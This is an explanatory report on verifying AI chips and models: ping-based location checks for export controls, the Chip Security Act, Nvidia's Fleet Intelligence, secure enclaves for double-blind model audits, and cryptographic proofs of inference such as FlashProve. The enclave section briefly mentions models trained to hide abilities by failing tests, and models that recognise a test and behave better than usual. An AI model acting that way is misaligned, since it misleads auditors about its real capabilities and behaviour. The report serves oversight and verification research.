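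CSET concluded that a ping-based system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". Its researchers compared pings with inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. This result depends on the costs and smuggling patterns the researchers chose to simulate. Pings also become relatively cheaper as the number of chips grows, because one landmark server can check many chips while an inspector has to travel to each site. In CSET's cost comparison, the best arrangement was probably pings plus a small number of inspections to follow up suspicious results.

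The study is less enthusiastic about pings than many of the bill's supporters, and says the method has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, so pings can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. Central Singapore, for example, is less than 20 miles from Johor Bahru in Malaysia. This imprecision matters if a licence names a particular building, but not if the only question is whether a chip is in China.

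Pings also can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia over the internet while every chip stays at its licensed location. Tech Policy Press similarly objected in 2025 that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026 to address this. Enforcing the rule will require customer records.

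A chip in a crate, or in a data centre cut off from the internet, can't respond to a ping. The lack of a response may still be useful if the owner has a duty to explain it. Inspectors could ask to see the chip, and an owner who could not produce it would have more trouble blaming a network problem.

Somebody must also record where each chip is supposed to be, so that the result of a location check can be compared with it. CSET recommends giving this job to a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. That body would track each chip's intended location through every change of owner and report any chip found elsewhere. Without a single responsible body, each reseller could assume that the next owner had taken over the duty.

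CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the reports. A chip designer that ran them would have to report its own customers and might lose sales. A customer that ran them would have an even stronger reason to hide a failed location check. A third party has less of a conflict of interest, though it would depend on BIS for its certification and might depend on the chip industry for its income.

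CSET would let companies choose among suitable methods at first, then have BIS decide after a testing period whether to require a particular one. This seems sensible because nobody has yet used the technology against determined smugglers on a large scale. However, companies could lobby to postpone the decision.

The value of these checks depends on what BIS does with the leads. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained. If BIS could investigate only 200 of the 3,376 flagged chips in the earlier example, and picked them at random, it would find about 59 of the 1,000 diverted ones. It would find more by looking for clusters, since 500 failures at one address are more suspicious than 500 scattered ones. Feldgoise says the aim is to disrupt large smuggling rings, because catching every chip is impossible.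 The checks would also force smugglers to spend money on evading them, but he thinks the resulting deterrence is impossible to measure.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and eight lawmakers from both parties introduced a House version on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). It would require "chip security mechanisms" on exported AI chips and make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains.

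The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the revised version's deadlines with those of the original.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic security mechanisms on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Duty to report suspected diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
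| Government assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if the assessment favours them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, within two years of the assessment |

If the revised bill became law in December 2026, exporters might not need the basic mechanisms until December 2027, or the stronger ones until December 2030. These are the latest dates the bill allows, so Commerce could act sooner.

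The bill would let Commerce choose among pings, facility inspections and statements from companies about where their chips are. A company's statement adds little to the promise it made when it bought the chips, while a ping gives evidence that does not depend on the company's honesty. Rehman, who has no legal training, also noticed that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not say that they must be unannounced. A reseller who knew the date could borrow another firm's servers for the day.

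Rehman also complains that the bill would allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. CSET's study lends some support to this complaint, because a location check is much less useful without such a record.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who sponsors the bill and once designed chips as a physicist, gave a different account in November. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

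Foster said Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request to confirm it, so the claim rests on his word. But it is consistent with Dorsey (2026), who notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have already demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. Still, the industry association also represents companies with fewer engineers than Nvidia, and "untested" is a fair description of a system that nobody has run on millions of chips in the hands of hostile owners. The committee's text makes some allowance for this by requiring only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect, which lets companies argue that the harder methods don't qualify.

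By October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In November senators were considering adding three chip-security bills to it, including the Chip Security Act. Congress almost always passes the defence bill, which makes it attractive to lawmakers who want to pass other measures. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Congress had still not passed the Chip Security Act.

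### Fleet Intelligence

Without waiting for the Act, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool if they were based outside the United States. The announcement came three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to Scott's committee. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia introduced it in 2025, and it covered more than 100,000 chips by the time of the announcement. It uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*.

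This contract term compels a technical check. It gives the customer a reason to run the location software, which gives Nvidia and BIS evidence about whether the customer is complying with the other terms. Neither the term nor the software would be very effective alone, since few smugglers would volunteer for tracking and a promise about location is hard to check remotely.

Nvidia can also penalise a neocloud without going to court, by refusing to sell it the next generation of chips, which its business depends on. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers would have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. The threat of losing access to new chips may deter a company that plans to stay in business more than a fine from a foreign government, but it would do little to deter a shell company set up for one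 shipment.

The arrangement has several weaknesses. Voltgrid News found that Nvidia had not announced a start date, which chips the requirement would cover, or what would happen to a company that refused. The requirement applies only to neoclouds, so a university or a server reseller could fall outside it. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100s and H200s in the Hsu case belong to an older family, although the H100 demonstrations suggest that the limit is in Nvidia's product rather than in the chips.

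If a neocloud sold its chips to a smuggler, the new owner would probably remove the software, and the chips would drop out of the system. Nvidia could then ask the neocloud where they had gone. Although the contract can't bind the smuggler, it can make the last apparently legitimate buyer account for the missing chips if Nvidia asks.

Nvidia decides whether to ask customers for location checks. It wrote the licence term, runs the tool and can drop the requirement, and it earns money from the customers it would have to punish. BIS can audit those customers but has no contractual right to make Nvidia keep the policy. The Chip Security Act would impose that duty on Nvidia, and under CSET's proposal an independent operator would run the servers instead of Nvidia.

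### Backdoors and kill switches

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a reduced-performance chip designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking, along with claims that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. It published no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained a backdoor.

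Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, expanded on the denial a few days later. He argued that a secret control built into a chip would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He gave the example of the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious weaknesses. He also rejected comparisons with software for finding or wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use it. Nvidia summed up its position as no backdoors, no kill switches and no spyware.

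The argument is strong against a hidden off-switch, for the reasons discussed under on-chip limits, but weaker against a location check. A chip that signs a random number reveals roughly where it is and gives the server no way to disable it. The check's design could also be public, so anyone could examine it. The check does create some new risks, because the signing software could contain bugs and a database of where the world's AI chips are would be a tempting target for spies.

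CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the bill, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. That overstates the clause it quotes, which only bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Nvidia would still be free to build an off-switch, and Congress could demand one later. Foster has said he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate, verified before they could connect. He told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. A Chinese buyer therefore has reason to expect location checks to lead to off-switches.

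John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Marketplace (2025) that compulsory tracking could backfire if the aim is to preserve American leadership in AI. Customers who distrust American chips may buy Chinese ones, over which Washington has no influence. As long as Nvidia's chips are much better than the alternatives, though, most buyers outside China will probably accept location checks.

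However, dropping the Chip Security Act would not make a suspicious customer much safer. A firmware update could probably add an off-switch like the one Petrie proposed, so the customer already depends on which updates Nvidia, or a government with power over Nvidia, chooses to sign.

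## Secure enclaves as evidence for auditors

Ping-based location checks depend on a secret key inside each chip. A chip can use the same kind of key to sign a statement about the software it is running. This could let an auditor test a developer's model without seeing its weights or revealing the tests to the developer. The tests would run in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner is not meant to read or change.

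### Why both sides keep secrets

Developers guard their weights because the weights are expensive to produce and a thief could run them without safeguards. Auditors have good reasons to guard their tests too. Petrie and colleagues point out that a developer who knew the questions could train a model to behave safely only on those questions, or to hide an ability by failing them. Questions also leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of about half of 31 models.

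Until recently, either the auditor or the developer had to risk exposing confidential material to the other. If an auditor sends questions through a developer's ordinary interface, the developer can read them, and only a contract or a no-logging promise protects the auditor. The developer could instead hand over its weights, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights in readable form just to keep a test secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods neglect the evaluator's privacy in particular.

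### From the factory key to the test result

An evaluation inside an enclave would go roughly as follows.

1. The manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip measures each layer of software as it loads. A measurement is a hash, a short string computed from the code, and changing a single character of the code gives a completely different hash.
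3. The auditor sends a fresh random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the measurements, and a new public key whose private half exists only inside the enclave. This report is the attestation.
4. The auditor checks the signature and the random number, which rules out an old report, and compares the measurements with published values.
5. If everything matches, the auditor encrypts the tests so that only the enclave can read them, and sends them. The developer makes the same checks before sending the weights.
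6. The enclave runs the tests, releases the results that both sides agreed to release, and shuts down.

The chip encrypts the enclave's memory throughout, so the operator of the machine should see only scrambled data.

A published measurement is of little use if nobody knows what software it corresponds to. Ideally, the source code is public and always compiles to the same program, so the auditor can calculate the expected measurement independently. The lowest layers of firmware are closed source, so the auditor has to trust the chip maker for those.

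The programs may also contain secrets. But if an auditor approves the developer's code without reading it, that code might copy the tests and send them out. PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, lets each side black out parts of its code as long as the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list would include adding two arrays of numbers but not opening a network connection.

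### Apple's public log

Apple has used attestation in a consumer product since 2024. When a request needs a larger AI model than an iPhone can run, the phone sends it to Apple's servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a design meant to stop the company's own staff from reading these requests. The servers have no remote login, even for engineers dealing with an outage, and they delete each request after answering it.

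Apple publishes the measurement of every version of the servers' software in a log that it can add to but cannot alter without detection. An iPhone encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements match an entry in the log. If Apple secretly installed a version that recorded requests, phones would not send it anything. If Apple put that version in the log, phones would send it requests, but researchers could find the recording code and prove that Apple had run it.

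They might not find it straight away, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind a log entry. Apple also writes the phone software that does the checking, so an auditor adopting the design would need an independent checker.

An AI developer could use a similar log to show that its safety classifiers were still running. A developer that removed one would have to log the changed software or fail attestation. At present, outsiders mostly have to take a developer's word that a safeguard is still in place months after it was announced.

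### Testing AI models inside enclaves

Researchers have tried enclave-based evaluation on a small scale. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt et al.) describes a 2024 pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) presents a prototype built at the University of Cambridge. The first trial with real secrets on both sides came in 2026, when Google DeepMind let outsiders test one of its Gemini models.

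| | 2024 pilot | 2025 Cambridge prototype | 2026 Gemini trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, standing in for a secret model | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size unpublished |
| Hardware | Nvidia H100 on Microsoft's cloud | Ordinary processor on Amazon's cloud | One Nvidia H100 on Google's cloud |
| Tests | Five rows of a public biology dataset | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Unreleased prompts on weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other harms |
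| Overhead | Under 5% for the enclave, by Nvidia's figure | 48 times the cost of a graphics chip without an enclave | Under 5%, by Nvidia's figure |
| Result | Completed in 28 minutes, mostly spent on approvals | 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% on the graphics chip | Completed, scores unpublished |

The Cambridge prototype's 48-fold cost came mainly from running without a graphics chip. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without one, and $0.12 on a graphics chip, so the enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect a graphics chip that supports enclaves to reduce the total overhead to as little as five times. The lower score came mainly from compressing the model, which scored 52.6% even outside the enclave. An auditor who tests a compressed model should ask whether compression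 has also changed its dangerous behaviour.

The Cambridge design goes further than the other two by linking the test to later use. The enclave records the result in a public log, together with hashes of the model and the test. When someone uses the model, a second enclave checks that the model it has loaded has the same hash. The user then has evidence that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested.

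*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the Gemini trial on 27 August. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used reserve prompts that the industry consortium MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set of prompts on harmful content in a local context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

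The trial showed that organisations with valuable secrets were willing to put them in the same enclave, though with some compromises. Because no scores were published, it gives the public no information about how safe Gemini is. Google could not rewrite all its proprietary code in time, so AVERI accepted that neither its own checks nor the approved list would cover everything that ran. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

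Google therefore owned the model, part of the unseen code, the verification service and the computers. The trial gave good protection against accidental leaks and curious employees, which matters because much test contamination is accidental. But AVERI would still have relied heavily on Google's good faith not to read the tests deliberately.

Larger models will be harder to test this way. The H100 in the trial has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 40 billion parameters at two bytes each. A trillion-parameter model would need at least 25 such chips to hold its weights, and the connections between the chips would need protection too. Trask and colleagues name clusters of enclaves as their next step, but consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing overhead. In the 2024 pilot, computation took only 71 seconds of the 28 minutes, even though everyone who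 had to approve the test was on the same call.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

If the chip's keys are still secret, a valid attestation shows that a genuine chip loaded software with a particular measurement and that the auditor's encrypted connection ends inside that enclave. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on chipmaker AMD's enclaves, explains that attestation proves "what code was loaded, not that the code is correct".

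The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them severe, when it audited the enclave system Meta built for AI features in WhatsApp (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). Some would have let an attacker get around the privacy protections while the attestation still appeared valid. Meta fixed the serious problems before launch. Apple's Private Cloud Compute has had flaws too, and the company paid an outside researcher $150,000 for finding one (Amir, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, 2026).

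An attestation also covers only the machine that produced it. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and promises not to train a model above a certain size. It could run 1,000 chips in enclaves, with true attestations that show no violation, and train a model above that size on the other 99,000. To rule this out, an auditor would need a reliable list of the developer's chips and some way to check what the unattested ones were doing.

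Evaluations have the same problem, because a developer could submit a cautious version of its model for testing and deploy a less cautious one. The Cambridge design would expose the switch if users reached the model through an enclave, but not if the developer used the less cautious version internally on ordinary machines. Although an enclave hides the tests from the developer's staff, the model may still recognise a test and behave better than usual.

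Secret tests also have a drawback for honest developers. A developer that learns only that its model failed 30% of the questions cannot fix the failures or argue that the questions were unfair. The developer and auditor could agree beforehand to release a sample of the failed questions, though the auditor would then have to replace them.

### When the audited company owns the building

Academic researchers showed in 2025 that people with physical access to current server chips could use cheap equipment to forge attestations. A developer who did this could read an auditor's tests, or convince the auditor that an approved program was running when it was not.

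AMD and Intel exclude physical attacks from their threat model, the set of dangers their enclaves are supposed to withstand. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that when a business rents a computer from a cloud company, the enclave protects the business from the company's administrators and from the software that manages its machines. The business still has to trust the company not to attack the running hardware. The primer argues that the recent attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude them, but AMD has begun to narrow the exclusion.

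The chip makers' exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable for most of their customers. A cloud company would gain little from physically attacking a machine to read a retailer's sales records, and it would lose a great deal of business if anyone found out. An audited developer has a much stronger motive, because the audit's result may decide whether it can release a model worth billions. It also has skilled hardware engineers and can work on the machine in private for months. Excluding physical attacks means trusting the owner of the building, but an audit is supposed to check whether that trust is justified.

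*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) had already argued in June that enclaves' threat models should include physical access. The Cambridge prototype, published the same month, relied on encrypted memory to stop physical attackers. Moving the machine to the auditor's premises would instead give the auditor an opportunity to steal the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to trust hardware, but they require far more computing.

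### What it costs to guard the machine

Inspection is the most direct remedy. Apple, whose threat model does include physical attackers, takes detailed images of each server's components before sealing it and checks the server again on arrival at the data centre. An outside observer monitors the process. Apple also publishes quarterly reports by an independent auditor on how it prepares and checks the servers, though the auditor gives no opinion on the AI services.

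Inspecting a whole fleet takes many skilled people, and inspecting only a sample can miss tampered servers. If a developer has tampered with 10 of its 1,000 servers, inspectors who examine 50 at random have about a 40% chance of finding at least one. An evaluation is easier to protect because it needs only a few machines, which the auditor can choose and examine thoroughly. But those machines are an obvious target, because everyone involved in the audit knows which ones will receive the tests. Apple, by contrast, makes it hard to steer a particular user's request to a compromised server.

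A tamper-evident case lets inspectors visit less often, and Ansari considers tamper evidence a more realistic standard for AI hardware than tamper-proofing. The case may be cheap, but it makes repairs expensive. If a part fails, a costly machine sits idle while technicians wait for an inspector before breaking the seal.

The parties could instead use a site guarded by someone independent of both. Keeping two guards on duty at all times takes 336 hours a week, or nine full-time guards. At an assumed $100,000 each, that is $900,000 a year, a trivial cost for a leading developer but one that a small nonprofit evaluator could not easily afford. The developer's weights would also have to leave its premises, which creates another opportunity for theft.

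*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes evidence that an enclave is running in a known data centre, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) would have an organisation vouch for particular machines. Both would help an auditor detect an enclave running on a stranger's premises. Neither would have helped much in the Gemini trial, because the company under test owned the data centre.

Apple faced a similar problem in June 2026, when it began extending its system to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company keeps a permanent ledger of all the Google hardware involved and, for the most sensitive components, requires attestations that depend on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple can insist on such terms because it is a valuable customer, but an evaluator working by invitation may not be able to.

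Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the auditor repeat the whole test on two systems from different manufacturers. This makes forgery less likely but leaks more likely. Suppose each system has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. A developer would have to compromise both to forge the result, so the chance of forgery falls from 5% to 0.25%. But either system could leak the tests or the weights, so the chance of a leak rises from 5% to 9.75%.

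Finally, a contract can forbid the developer to interfere with the machine and penalize it for doing so. Such a clause is easy to write, but a careful physical attack may leave no trace. In the deterrence model from the first section, if cheating is worth $100 million and the chance of detection is 2%, the penalty has to be at least $5 billion. Seals and inspections that raise that chance to 50% would reduce the required penalty to $200 million.

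Even the smaller sum may be too large to enforce under a contract. American courts generally reject agreed damages far above the likely loss, and an evaluator whose tests leak may lose only the cost of writing new ones. A legislature could instead set a penalty based on what the developer stood to gain.

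## Proving which model answered: FlashProve

A developer can serve customers a different model from the one an auditor tested and approved. It may do this without malice, for example by sending some requests to a smaller model or compressing the weights further when it is short of chips. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other ways to save money, such as shortening long conversations and reusing old answers, and notes that customers can't detect occasional substitutions from the text alone. Attestation can show what software a chip loaded, but the chip's owner may be able to forge it. A cryptographic proof of inference (running a finished model) relies on mathematics instead of the chip.

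On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that its researchers built with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs of which model answered could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements", which limit how fast developers advance.

### Fixing the weights

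The developer starts by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The usual method is a tree of hashes. The developer cuts the weights into blocks, hashes each block, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left. Nobody knows how to find another set of weights that gives the same final hash. To show later that a block belongs to the tree, the developer reveals the block and one neighbouring hash per level, which is 20 hashes for a million blocks.

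A plain hash tree does not protect a secret model for long, because every proof reveals a little of what is in the tree. Solberg (2026) calculates in *Sable* that about 19,000 proofs from a competing system, which uses a plain tree, would reveal enough to reconstruct all the weights. FlashProve's commitment hides the weights, but the developer needs a new one after at most 688,127 batches of requests, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch.

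The auditor also has to know that the commitment matches the model it tested. If the weights are public, anyone can check this by recomputing the hash. If they are secret, the auditor should require proofs tied to the published commitment for the answers to its own tests. Otherwise the developer could commit to the cheaper model from the start and pass every later check.

### How a short check can cover a long calculation

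A model's answer results from trillions of multiplications and additions. The auditor could check the answer by repeating them all, but would need the weights. The sumcheck protocol, which Sable and several earlier systems use, avoids this by letting a developer prove the total of a huge table of numbers to someone who never adds them up.

Suppose the table has two rows, with 3 and 5 in row 0 and 2 and 7 in row 1. The total is 17. The formula f(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy gives all four entries when x is the row and y is the column, each numbered 0 or 1. It also gives values for rows and columns outside the table, such as f(4, 3).

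1. The developer claims that the total is 17 and sends the line 8 + x as the sum of row x. The auditor checks that the line gives 8 for row 0 and 9 for row 1, which add up to 17.
2. The auditor picks a random number, say 4. The line gives 12 there, so the developer must now show that "row 4" adds up to 12.
3. The developer sends −1 + 14y as the formula for row 4. Its values at 0 and 1 are −1 and 13, which add up to 12.
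4. The auditor picks another random number, say 3, where the second line gives 41. The auditor then checks against the commitment that f(4, 3) really is 41.

If the developer claimed a total of 18, it would have to send a false line, such as 8 + 2x. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and this one crosses the true line at 0. Unless the auditor picked 0, the developer would have to defend another false number in the next step, and would eventually face a check against the committed table. Sable picks from about 2¹²⁴ numbers, so the developer's chance of escaping by luck is negligible. A table with a billion entries needs only about 30 rounds. Matrix multiplication, which is most of what a language model does, consists of many such sums.

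The last step requires a trustworthy value from the committed data, which the auditor gets through random spot checks. Before committing, the developer stretches the data with an error-correcting code, similar to the kind that lets a scratched CD play. If the code doubles the length, the encoded versions of any two different sets of data differ in more than half their positions. If the developer changes one weight, each position the auditor opens therefore has a better than even chance of exposing the change. After 40 positions, the chance of missing it is below one in a trillion. Real systems open more because a dishonest developer might commit to data that isn't a valid encoding. Sable opens 153 positions in each column of weights.

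In practice, the developer's program computes the random numbers itself by hashing everything it has produced so far, so the auditor does not have to send them. The program has to fix each answer before it can compute the next random number. The result is a file that anyone can check later. A zero-knowledge proof also mixes in random values that hide the weights without affecting the checks.

### What FlashProve achieved

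Most of the measurements below come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026). Solberg details what each proof covers.

| | FlashProve |
|---|---|
| Test model | Meta's Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 17 billion |
| Hardware for proving | One Nvidia H100, 24 processor cores and about 290 GB of ordinary memory |
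| Speed | About 110 tokens a second in batches of 24 requests; 17 a second for a single request |
| Cost | 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary inference |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB for a 1,024-token request |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, with no GPU |
| Setup | 39 minutes to commit to the weights; each client downloads 6.5 MB |
| Longest request | 1,024 tokens |
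| Output tokens checked | One per proof by default |
| Decoding | Only the model's most likely next token; no random sampling |

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens in batches, and about a minute for a single request. It is faster partly because it does work only for the parameters that each token uses.

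The restrictions in the last two rows of the table are serious. AI services usually choose each token partly at random, but FlashProve's default proof shows only that one token is the committed model's top choice after a given stretch of text. Checking every token of a 500-token answer this way would take 500 proofs, totaling 77 minutes of GPU time and 9.4 GB of files. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but against a looser standard. FlashProve also can't detect whether the developer cut an answer short.

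Song points out that the overhead of 70 to 95 times is relative to prefill, the stage in which a model reads a whole prompt at once. Writing an answer one token at a time usually takes more resources per token, so the overhead relative to the whole process of answering may be lower.

Finally, FlashProve proves facts about a slightly different model from the one a developer would normally run. Ordinary inference uses floating-point numbers, whose rounding can vary with the order in which a chip adds them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* discusses how a model can answer the same question differently even when set to always pick its top choice. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so FlashProve uses an integer version of the model. The integer version's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

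### What Lean checked

Claude helped build FlashProve. Constantin reports that Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. The Lean proofs cover three properties: an honest developer can pass the check (completeness), a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of passing (soundness), and the developer's proof does not reveal the weights (zero knowledge).

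The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The fast verifier, written in C++, agreed with it on every test proof, but neither the fast verifier nor the program that produces the proofs has such a guarantee. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic warns the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match, so a person still has to read the Lean statements and compare them.

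A faulty prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the developer's weights or make honest answers fail verification. A faulty verifier could accept a false claim and mislead the auditor, so the auditor should also check disputed proofs with the Lean version. Similar gaps have occurred in another proof system, SP1 Hypercube. Gunton's review of its Lean verification describes both the known limits and further gaps that people found later.

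### Catching a 1% swap

Proving every answer would require roughly 70 to 95 extra GPUs for each one that serves customers. An auditor can instead ask for proofs of a random sample. Suppose a developer secretly answers 1% of requests with another model, and cannot produce a valid proof for any of those answers. The developer escapes only if the auditor's n random checks miss every one of them. The chance of catching it is therefore

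1 − 0.99ⁿ.

For n = 300, this is 1 − 0.049, or about 95%. A 95% chance of catching the developer takes 29 checks if it swaps 10% of answers, and about 3,000 if it swaps 0.1%.

Proving 0.1% of responses would add between 7% (0.001 × 70) and 9.5% (0.001 × 95) to the developer's GPU time. At that rate, 300 checks cover 300,000 responses. The number of checks needed depends on the share of answers swapped, and hardly at all on total traffic. A service with 100 million responses a day would also need about 300 checks to catch a swap of 1% of its answers on any given day, which would add less than 0.03% to its GPU time. A single H100 could produce those proofs in under 50 minutes, and an auditor could check them on one processor thread in under two hours.

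So cost is not the main obstacle to auditing a large service. The harder part is meeting the conditions that make the calculation true.

### Conditions for a fair sample

Above all, the developer must commit to its responses before the auditor draws the sample. A developer that knew which 300 responses the auditor would check could use the approved model for those and another model for the rest. If it could edit its records after the draw, it could rerun the sampled prompts on the approved model and present the new answers as the originals. Publishing a hash of all prompts and responses every hour would prevent both, provided the auditor then drew a random sample that the developer could not predict.

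A developer could still record one answer and send the customer another. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes collecting evidence with taps on a data centre's network, then sampling at random from records committed in advance. The taps would make the log harder to falsify. Auditors could also pose as ordinary customers and later demand proofs of the answers they received. Checking a proof requires the prompt and the answer, which these auditors would already have, so they would not need to read anyone else's conversations. But posing as customers would not show them what the developer serves to a particular government or to its own researchers.

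Every response must also be eligible for the draw. FlashProve's 1,024-token limit would let a developer use a different model for every longer conversation without risking a failed proof. A missing proof must count against the developer, or the developer would decline the 1% of challenges it couldn't meet.

The calculation also assumes that swapped answers always fail and honest ones always pass. FlashProve's default setting meets neither assumption. Another model will often choose the same token as the approved one, and a proof about that token would be valid. If the two models agree 80% of the time, only 0.2% of responses fail when the developer swaps 1%, and the auditor needs about 1,500 checks. Honest responses can also fail if the developer serves the ordinary 16-bit model. Based on the measured differences between that model and the integer version, 300 honest responses could produce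 20 to 28 failures, and a 1% swap would add at most three. For the simple calculation to work, the developer would have to serve the integer version. Otherwise, the auditor would have to accept some tolerance.

### Two other designs

Proofs of inference have improved quickly. In 2024, zkLLM could prove an inference from models of up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes, while zkGPT proved one from the much smaller GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) combined many small proofs into larger ones to cover bigger models. Two designs from November 2026, Sable and FlashProve-Next, address different weaknesses in FlashProve. Despite its name, FlashProve-Next comes from an independent researcher, not Anthropic.

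| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test model | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion | 0.6 billion, with partial tests on larger ones |
| Arithmetic | Integer version | Integer version | Ordinary floating point, within set tolerances |
| What it checks | One top-choice token by default | Every token, random sampling and where the answer stops | A random sample of calculations and tokens |
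| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Designed to, but part of the argument is unfinished |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | About 8 MB |

Sable comes closest to what the sampling calculation assumes, because one proof covers a whole answer. It handles up to 16,384 tokens. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and a 4,096-token request costs about 6 cents. But a developer with secret weights can't use Sable, because its proofs gradually reveal them. Any developer using Sable would also have to serve its integer version of the model, whose top choice of token matches the original's at only 86.3% of positions.

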